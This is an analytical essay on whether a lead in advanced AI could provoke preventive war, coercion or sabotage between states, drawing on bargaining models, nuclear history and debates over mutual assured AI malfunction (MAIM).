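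Statistical results are mixed. In 2003 the political scientist Douglas Lemke found little sign that the preventive motive was a common cause of war. In 2015 Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson found that war did become more likely when states could expect a large shift in power. Bell and Johnson forecast future power from past trends, which is closer to what a government would know when it decides. Researchers usually measure power using population, troop numbers, steel output and similar data, which tend to change slowly. In Powell's theory slow shifts shouldn't cause war, so weak results from such data are limited evidence about a technology that might change the balance in months.

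The record may also understate the motive for preventive war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that a state may decide not to build a powerful weapon if it expects to be attacked for doing so. The threat of preventive war would then have worked, but no war would appear in the record.

Nuclear programs are a closer comparison with AI, because a successful one shifts power suddenly. In 2010 Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on such programs between 1941 and 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but didn't carry out. They found that governments were more likely to attack or consider it when they felt especially threatened by the country seeking the bomb. The American government discussed attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. It decided to wait, and China tested its first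 bomb in October 1964. The United States was by then used to living with one nuclear-armed rival, and a few Chinese bombs would not have changed the balance much for years. A leader in AI would find waiting harder if it expected its rival's first AGI system to end its superiority at once.

### Fighting to keep a monopoly on AGI

Burdette and Demelash, of the research organization RAND, have made the most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. They asked how the development of AGI would affect the risk of preventive war, without assessing whether AGI is coming. They applied their own framework of four variables to three scenarios for how the pressure to act might lead to an attack. From this, they judged that war is unlikely in absolute terms but, as mentioned earlier, more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of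 Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general. Both findings are the two analysts' judgments, not statistical estimates.

The framework's four variables, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the various preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway. "Conflict" includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it was stronger.

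The first variable depends on how quickly AGI would spread through an economy and an army. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the RAND analysis to mean that slow diffusion lowers the risk, because a lagging state can expect to catch up. Slow diffusion also means that a rival's first AGI system would take time to threaten the leader. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a military reason to expect modest shifts in power. Armed forces adapt quickly to one another, so even a perfect intelligence would have a limited chance of an easy victory. The paper concludes that policymakers who accept this will feel less pressure to attack. Policymakers who expect a sudden and decisive shift will not find the argument reassuring.

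It is doubtful that an attack would work. Bombing a laggard's data centers would destroy chips, which are slow to replace, but not the researchers or what they know. The laggard could also keep copies of its models elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a leader could feasibly eliminate a rival's AI program, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. A leader with AGI might do better than they expect, since it could use its AI to find targets and plan the attack. This is one reason an attack to preserve a monopoly could be more likely than an attack to prevent one.

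The harm a country would suffer from attacking a nuclear power is easier to judge. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough warheads to do unacceptable damage. If China had 600 warheads, for example, 30 would survive.

Americans have begun to discuss preventive action in public. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on AGI, recommended exercises to test when and how the United States should intervene to stop China from developing it. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), reported that at an online event on September 4 Stokes discussed options ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centers, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, noted that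 Stokes had served in government. The arms analyst William Hartung called the idea of an attack extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat one as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets that included the American mainland. He said he wanted to deter a war by making the consequences clear. None of these people speaks for a government, but the exchange suggests that nobody should expect a strike on data centers to stay limited.

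The fourth variable resembles the 1950 argument by supporters of war that the Soviet Union was already fighting. A leader can accept the end of its monopoly if it expects its rival to use AGI for trade and prestige, but it will see less difference between fighting now and later if it expects the rival to attack or blackmail it at the first opportunity.

Uncertainty affects all four. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a separate analysis of the race to AGI, suggests that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also make leaders hesitate to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. This may be another reason why a monopoly is the more dangerous case. Once one country has AGI, it has seen what the technology can do, and it no longer sees its rival's program as a gamble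 on something that may not work.

### Durable advantages and short leads

The RAND report concludes that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and "durable first-mover advantages." This seems to conflict with the bargaining model's result on short leads, since a leader with a lasting advantage could benefit from it without attacking.

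A lead can be short and still offer a durable advantage if the leader has to stay ahead for some time to secure it. Suppose the leader needs two years alone with AGI to build missile defenses that its rival could never overcome, but the rival is only seven months behind. The leader then has a strong motive to attack, because delaying the rival could make its advantage permanent. It could wait if the rival were three years behind, and it would have less reason to attack if it couldn't gain a permanent advantage. The prospect of a durable advantage would alarm the rival whether it was seven months or three years behind.

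The model's numbers can show how much an attack would have to achieve. Suppose the leader gets 80 percent of the monthly prize while it is ahead and 50 percent once the laggard catches up, so each extra month of lead is worth 30 percent of the monthly prize. The lead has seven months left. This time, an attack only delays the laggard by some number of months instead of settling the dispute for good.

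| Cost of the attack to the leader | Delay needed, 7 months of lead left | Delay needed, 60 months of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 44 months | 94 months |

A shorter lead again makes an attack more attractive, because the leader would enjoy the extra months sooner. But to be worthwhile, an attack that costs as much as the war in the earlier example has to set the laggard back by almost four years. Few attacks on data centers would do that unless the leader repeated them or also cut off the supply of new chips. If the attack secured a permanent advantage, it would be worth 28 to the leader with seven months left, and a cost of 10 would no longer deter that leader.

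A measure that costs only 2 is worthwhile if it gains the leader just seven months. A leader that feared losing its monopoly would therefore probably try sabotage, cyberattacks or tighter chip controls first, and the danger of war would depend partly on how the laggard responded.

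## What a state can extract by threat while it is ahead

A leader that doesn't want to attack can still use the threat of attack to seek concessions while it is ahead. In the bargaining model, such concessions kept a leader with a long lead at peace. But the model assumed that the laggard would start conceding at once and continue for as long as the lead lasted. Real governments stall, haggle and break agreements, and these tactics work better against a leader that is short of time.

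### Threats that expire

A leader has to be able to carry out its threat before its lead is gone. Suppose the lead lasts seven months, and the leader needs three months to turn its better AI into something that could do serious harm. It then has four months to make a demand, wait for an answer and act on a refusal. Instead of refusing outright, the laggard can stall by asking what exactly the leader wants, proposing talks and complying with a small part of the demand. If it stalls for four months, the threat lapses. The leader can set a deadline, but if the laggard hasn't complied by then, the leader must attack or reveal that it was bluffing. A short lead does make a threat to act soon easier to believe, because the leader gains nothing by waiting.

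A laggard that gives in may later be able to take back what it gave. In the bargaining model, where the whole prize is worth 100, a laggard that gives up a fifth of it for seven months loses about 1.4. If it gave up the same fifth forever, it would lose 20. A leader that threatens harm worth 10 could therefore obtain the temporary concession but not the permanent one. But the leader gains little from a concession that lasts only seven months.

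A leader with little time should therefore demand concessions that the laggard can't easily reverse. A company can restart a paused training run on the day the lead ends, but it would need much longer to rebuild a dismantled data center, and a country that has surrendered its advanced chips may be unable to replace them. The laggard will resist these demands most because they are hard to reverse.

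The laggard also has to believe that the demands will stop, and a short lead can help. If the leader asks for a trade concession, the laggard can expect the pressure to end in seven months, when the leader will have nothing left to threaten it with. A demand to dismantle data centers removes that reassurance, because complying would lengthen the lead. Finland had a similar reason to refuse Stalin's demand for islands in 1939.

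### What the atomic monopoly gained

American officials knew that their atomic monopoly would end. As Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes, their decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilization depended on how long they thought the monopoly would last. Yet the United States made very little use of the bomb to extract concessions.

The clearest attempt came during the war with Japan, when the US nuclear monopoly had just begun. After the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman warned Japan that more atomic bombs would follow unless it surrendered. Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing, although by then the Soviet Union had also attacked it.

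Truman suggested in his memoirs that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear threat. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), he never made such a threat. Soviet troops had stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date of March 2, and they left by May, after Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support. That August the Soviet Union pressed Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, met resistance and dropped the demand.

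The political scientist Paul Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, sees a pattern of probing and retreat that continued through the Berlin crisis of 1948–49. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin, mainly to stop the creation of a West German state. In July the United States announced that it was sending 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. These planes could not carry atomic bombs, and the Soviet government probably knew it. Avey thinks the deployment made little difference, because Soviet leaders already expected the Americans to use atomic weapons in any war. They were careful from the start. For example, they left Western supply flights alone, even though just jamming radars would have caused a great deal of trouble.

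Avey attributes some of this caution to the bomb, but admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an atomic response when they made decisions about Berlin. In any case, the Soviet Union was making the demands there. Officials on both sides had doubted that an airlift could supply the city, but the Western powers held out with one, and in May 1949 the Soviet government lifted the blockade without getting what it wanted. Berlin is therefore better evidence that a target can outlast a threat than that a state could use the bomb to extract concessions.

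The American atomic monopoly may even have made it harder for the United States to win concessions from the Soviet Union. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate his country. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but privately told his scientists to build one quickly. One would expect a lagging state to behave this way if it thought its rival's lead would fade. The historian David Holloway concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

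The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect test, because the United States took a long time to turn it into a usable force. In a simulated attack that General Curtis LeMay ordered after taking over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles. Soviet spies supplied fairly accurate information about American strength, including the number of bombs. A leading state that could use its advantage within weeks might be more successful at coercion and more tempted to try it.

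### The wider record of nuclear threats

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, provides the largest body of evidence. It covers 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change the status quo or face military force. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force. The first American threat in the data dates from 1961, so none come from the years of the American nuclear monopoly.

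Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and threats by states without them 32 percent. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference between nuclear and nonnuclear states was not statistically significant. This suggests that nuclear weapons did not help threats succeed, rather than that they made success less likely.

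Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion. They are of little use for seizing what a state wants, since they may destroy it. Using them would provoke a severe international reaction. And a state that is trying to change the status quo seldom has its survival at stake, so its target doubts that it would risk that reaction. The American nuclear arsenal, for instance, did not help free the hostages in Tehran in 1979.

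Success rates can mislead, however, because a stronger state may ask for more. In a hypothetical example from a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 percent. If each group gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. Kyle Beardsley raised another problem in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. Ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear states may face harder disputes than other states.

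Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis, a result he defended on Duck of Minerva. But his data include many crises in which nobody tried to coerce anyone. In those data, for example, the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo counts as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither country had threatened the other.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both sides have drawn conclusions from the wrong cases. Only six of the 50 pairs of states they take from Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser looked for cases since 1945 in which a state made a demand and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons, and they found ten.

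| Year | Threat by | Target | Demand | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France and United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France and United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
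| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No, then yes after a second threat |
| 1969 | United States | Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting militants and hand over 20 suspects | No |

Three successes out of ten is a higher rate than many skeptics would expect, but reclassifying one case would change it by ten percentage points. Sechser and Fuhrmann, for example, count the British and French withdrawal from Suez as a success, while Downes and Glaser think the two countries very likely left for reasons other than the threat.

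Downes and Glaser's explanation is more useful for thinking about AI than the success rate they report. In most crises, both sides already know about the nuclear weapons, and a state that would give in to them avoids the crisis or backs down early. The states that remain in a crisis are determined, so the size of an arsenal no longer predicts who will win. The exception is a threat that the target did not expect. Japan had entered and fought the Second World War without taking atomic bombs into account, and suddenly had to. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the published version of the paper, keeps this distinction.

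If they are right, an AI leader would have the most leverage just after revealing something its rival did not know was possible. A rival that had watched the lead for years would already have decided which demands to refuse. A leader with a secret breakthrough would therefore have another reason to act quickly.

It is less clear how far Sechser and Fuhrmann's three reasons apply to AI. A state could use a cyberattack to shut down a port without destroying it, and other countries would probably react less severely than to a nuclear strike. The threat would be easier to believe for that reason, but it would also be less frightening.

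### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

An AI leader could demand far more if its rival could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. Such a strike could begin and end a war within hours and leave the defender at the attacker's mercy. A defender that knew it was helpless might give in to a threat, so the attacker might not have to launch the strike.

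AI could combine data from satellites and other sensors to find mobile missile launchers and submarines, improve missile defenses, or break into the networks that carry launch orders. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. Before the last of 12 planned American missile submarines first went to sea, undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

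In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon rejects the idea that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. He argues that a state without AGI would still have many ways to protect its ability to retaliate. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys and move its weapons at random. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. An attacker would also need thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation it could never rehearse, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

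Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that seawater blocks radar and that modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. A defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or hang netting over roads to hide its launchers. Some states have prepared to retaliate even if an attack cuts off their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand.

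They point out that a 95 percent effective strike would still leave ruinous retaliation. Even a much more effective strike could not be relied on to destroy every warhead. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, and each attempt is independent. Six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 400. At 99.9 percent, that chance would still be only slightly better than even. Warheads on the same submarine would survive or sink together, but that would not help the attacker much. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of sinking each of 12 submarines would have a 46 percent chance of missing at least one, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

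These replies are persuasive if the rival has time to respond. Winter-Levy concedes that dangerous windows could open if AI creates new advantages faster than other states can adapt. A rival could deploy decoys and netting quickly but not new submarines, and hiding nuclear devices in a foreign city would create dangers of its own. The leader would face delays too, since it could not fill an ocean with new sensors in seven months, however good its designs were. During a short lead, both sides would mostly have to use the equipment they already had, so the main danger would come from software that analyzes existing data or attacks existing networks. The rival might not notice that its launchers had become easier to find, because it would be hard to tell from outside that the leader was using better AI to analyze satellite images.

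Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on command networks perhaps the most plausible threat to a state's ability to retaliate. Fearon points out that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. The attacker also could not test the cyberattack on the real network without risking the war it hoped to avoid.

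Nuclear weapons don't protect a state against every kind of pressure. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win, even with a weaker army. This is why the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear program, despite being far richer and having thousands more warheads. The target may not be willing to bid on matters it considers less important, so an AI leader might well get its way on those.

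For a state with a short lead, the demands most worth making, such as dismantling a rival's AI industry, are also the ones the rival is most likely to consider vital. A government that thought AI would determine its country's future might accept a considerable risk of nuclear war rather than give up its data centers. The leading state could probably obtain smaller concessions, but the rival could take back many of them once the lead ended.

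### Cyberattacks and the Mythos lead

Cyberattack is the closest an AI lead comes today to giving a state something to threaten with. Pruet and colleagues use cyberattack as an example of "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a narrow area. In April 2026 the United States gained Mythos, a model that China could not match at finding software flaws.

The advantage in finding flaws did not last long. On June 24 the Chinese security company 360 said it had developed a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It called the American model a strategic capability that China could not do without. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that within days, security researchers judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), to be on par with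 Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding, though behind American models in other areas. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which beat two newer American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding flaws in real software but did less well on other security tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

Exclusive access to this level of bug-finding thus lasted less than three months on some tasks and about four months by a broader standard. The July tests of Kimi K3 showed that the American lead in turning flaws into working attacks lasted longer. But a government that began planning in April to coerce China with Mythos would still have had very little time.

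No state is known to have demanded anything from another by threatening to use Mythos or a similar model against it. A private demand might have stayed secret, and the American government did not own the model. Cyber capabilities are also hard to use as threats. If the leader names the flaw it plans to exploit, the target can fix it, but otherwise the target may not believe the flaw exists. The leader could prove its ability by attacking something minor, but that might use up a valuable flaw.

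The lagging state's own models further weaken such threats. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. A government with a model like that can search its own systems for the flaws the leader has been saving, although it then has to fix them. A leader that expects to lose its advantage within months may gain more by secretly breaking into the lagging state's networks than by announcing what it could do. That access could outlast the lead, at least until the lagging state had a model good enough to find it.

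## Whether a state that is behind would attack a rival's AI projects

A state that is behind has a reason to act early if it expects its rival's lead to keep growing. In the bargaining model, it goes to war if it would lose more from the coming drop in its chance of winning than from the war itself. But it may not need to win a war, because it could instead damage the leader's AI projects or threaten to do so. Some analysts think the fear of such sabotage could keep the peace.

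### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power can ignore a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, because the rival could do what it likes to other states if it keeps control of a superintelligence, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Other states will therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeds, they conclude, and a government that foresees this won't attempt one.

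A state would escalate in steps, beginning by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then turn to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The clearest trigger is what the proposal calls an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as AI research that AI carries out with full autonomy, rather than only assisting people.

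Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it can do any harm, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, though both are preventive rather than preemptive. MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on making the result more stable, for example by discussing red lines and allowing inspections.

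MAIM assumes that a lead compounds. If a seven-month lead stayed small and then faded, the laggard could wait seven months instead of risking a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to change this, and quote the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay criticizing MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reader defending MAIM conceded that states have less incentive for sabotage if they are confident that the gap in capabilities will stay small, but added that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capabilities if progress sped up. If leads always faded, a threat to bomb data centers would have no purpose, though a laggard might still use cheap cyberattacks to shorten a rival's lead.

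Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises, assuming that China trails the United States. The first is that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, the second is that China would then be willing to sabotage American AI, and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the probability of the first premise at about 70 percent, and that of each of the others at about 60 percent if the ones before it hold.

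### Whether China would expect to lose its power

Delaney uses "almost powerless" to mean that the Communist Party has fallen or that China is no longer a great power. The main reason to expect this is an intelligence explosion, during which the leader could use its growing lead to hold back its rivals' AI programs while building an economic and then a military advantage. China would be no safer if the superintelligence escaped American control. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence services to follow American progress closely, and thinks they would have time to notice an explosion that lasted months or years.

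On the other side, nuclear deterrence might survive even a superintelligent rival, for the reasons Fearon and others have given. Wildeford and Delaney also note that China stayed only about six months behind from 2022 to 2025, and that it could probably steal a model it was unable to build. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a steady gap today is little evidence of what would happen after research became autonomous. This is a good reply, since a gap can be steady just before the lead starts to compound. But to act on it, Chinese leaders would have to believe it before the gap widened. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can also report what an American laboratory has built more easily than they can predict how it will affect the balance of power.

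RAND analyst Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the sudden leap MAIM is meant to prevent is unlikely. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and companies would still have to manufacture products. No single moment would then offer absolute dominance or be the obvious time to attack. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts, by most accounts, see the competition as gradual and don't expect to fall suddenly and hopelessly behind.

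However, gradual progress is only partly reassuring. A lead can compound slowly, and a state that fell a little further behind every month would have no obvious moment to strike but more and more reason to regret waiting. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that the calm could end if one clear threshold appeared.

### Whether China would attack

Delaney counts the second premise as true only if Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. The best reason to expect such sabotage is the commitment problem. Before gaining a decisive advantage, the United States can promise to leave China alone, but it is hard to see what would hold it to that promise afterward. It might still keep its word because it would lose trade, and perhaps some of its cities, in a confrontation, but China would be relying on an American calculation that could change.

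The best reason to doubt that China would attack is its fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be far more dangerous, and American commanders might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Chinese leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI developers become very good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a state that is behind will be able to threaten them only with missiles, and MAIM will become dangerously unstable.

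Critics also doubt that a laggard could do enough damage. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI requires data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. The Modern War Institute, at West Point, similarly observes that new American sites, including one in Texas planned for 11 gigawatts, concentrate enormous value in a few fixed places. Both claims can be true, because a laggard might interrupt the leader's largest training run by disabling a few sites but would have to hit many more to stop the leader's AI research.

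A state that is behind would also have to know when to attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed account of this problem. A model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, so the leader can approach full autonomy in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. If the state that is behind waits until autonomous research has begun, it may have very little time left to act. The paper also argues that MAIM is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), from AI Frontiers, likewise argues that progress toward superintelligence is harder to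 observe than MAIM assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They also say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. They think poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

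The comparison with cyberattacks is not very convincing. A country gives up almost nothing by staying far away from attacking the American power grid, but staying far away from automated AI research would mean giving up some of the most valuable uses of AI. The leader therefore has a strong reason to go as close to the line as it can. The reply about visibility is a fair defense of MAIM, which didn't create the problem, but the proposal still has to work despite it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

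Current norms are another obstacle to an attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

A country further behind than China may have more reason to attack. Delaney lists China's hope of catching up among the reasons it might hold back, and notes that Russia has no such hope. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An American lead could therefore look short to China but permanent to Russia, which has a very large nuclear arsenal.

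### Whether the United States would back down

Most Americans presumably care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. A settlement that left both countries as great powers would satisfy most American aims, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Delaney thinks China's willingness to accept limits matters a great deal, because the United States would be much less likely to give in if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

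But American politicians might treat any concession as surrender. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Or they might move the work to protected sites and continue it there. Delaney replies that the move would take time and money, which would help China catch up.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised the more basic objection that a state gains little by abandoning its project to avoid sabotage, since successful sabotage would do little more than end the project anyway. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the leader and an attempt to build it costs 5. Even if sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping the attempt, trying is worth 10 on average, twice what it costs. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 percent of the time before the attempt was not worth making. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than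 delay a project, and concludes that a state that is behind would have to threaten wider punishment, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

In response, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the leader. The leader would have to spend research money on protection, and it might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it pressed on, other states would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but they fall well short of deterring every state from trying, and a state that was behind, knew the leader's intentions and had failed to stop it might be more likely to go to war than before. Hendrycks and Khoja still doubt that a state expecting such a response would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences.

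Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman looked at the same problem from the leader's side in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argued that if the United States believes superintelligence would be militarily decisive, it should expect China to believe this too and perhaps to fight over it. The belief that makes a race attractive therefore makes it dangerous, and both countries would do better to cooperate if they could trust each other. This argument works only if both governments hold the belief. If only the United States does, it can race without provoking an attack until China comes to believe it too.

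Delaney multiplies the three probabilities to get about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will restrain American AI. The same estimates imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |
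| China causes the delay, and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |

The implied probability of serious sabotage is therefore 42 percent, and the United States refuses to back down in two out of five of those cases. Refusing need not mean war, since the United States might protect its data centers and keep working. These figures are one analyst's judgments, and if each probability were ten percentage points lower, the chance that MAIM restrained the United States would fall from 25 to 15 percent.

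### What an attack would gain

The effect of an attack might be as temporary as the lead it was meant to end. MIRI points out that developers who discover interference with a training run can go back to the last good version. As with a strike on a laggard, the main loss would be chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Even without new chips, the target would recover some of what it had lost. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it. Suppose an attack destroyed three-quarters of the leader's chips, and the computing power needed for a given capability halved every eight months. After 16 months, the remaining quarter could do what all the chips had done before. If the halving time were four months,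 recovery would take eight months. The real delay could be longer, because a country with fewer chips would also discover better algorithms more slowly.

How much a delay helps the laggard depends on what it does in the meantime. If it is eight months behind and keeps working, a six-month delay to the leader cuts the gap to two months. A 12-month delay puts the laggard four months ahead, which gives the former leader a reason to attack. Unless both sides stop, successful sabotage may only change which side fears falling behind. If the laggard is too weak to use the time, a compounding lead will start growing again once the leader has rebuilt.

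A state that is behind may be better off stealing the leader's AI models than attacking its projects. The reader who defended MAIM suggested that theft is itself a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is also much less likely than an attack to start a war. A state that can still steal the leader's best models has little reason to bomb the data centers that hold them.

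Attacks on nuclear programs show how hard such delays are to estimate. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq never rebuilt it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower technical route to the bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons program where none had existed. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. Israel probably gained some time, but nobody can say how much, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

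Estimates of how long attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program have varied even more. In June 2025 the United States joined an Israeli air campaign and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump said the attack had obliterated them. The Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, in a much wider war. An earlier cyberattack had achieved less. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

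In both countries, an attack made the program harder to watch. This is a particular problem for MAIM, which depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. A government could hide copies of an AI model more easily than a uranium stockpile, although it would still need large data centers to train a better one.

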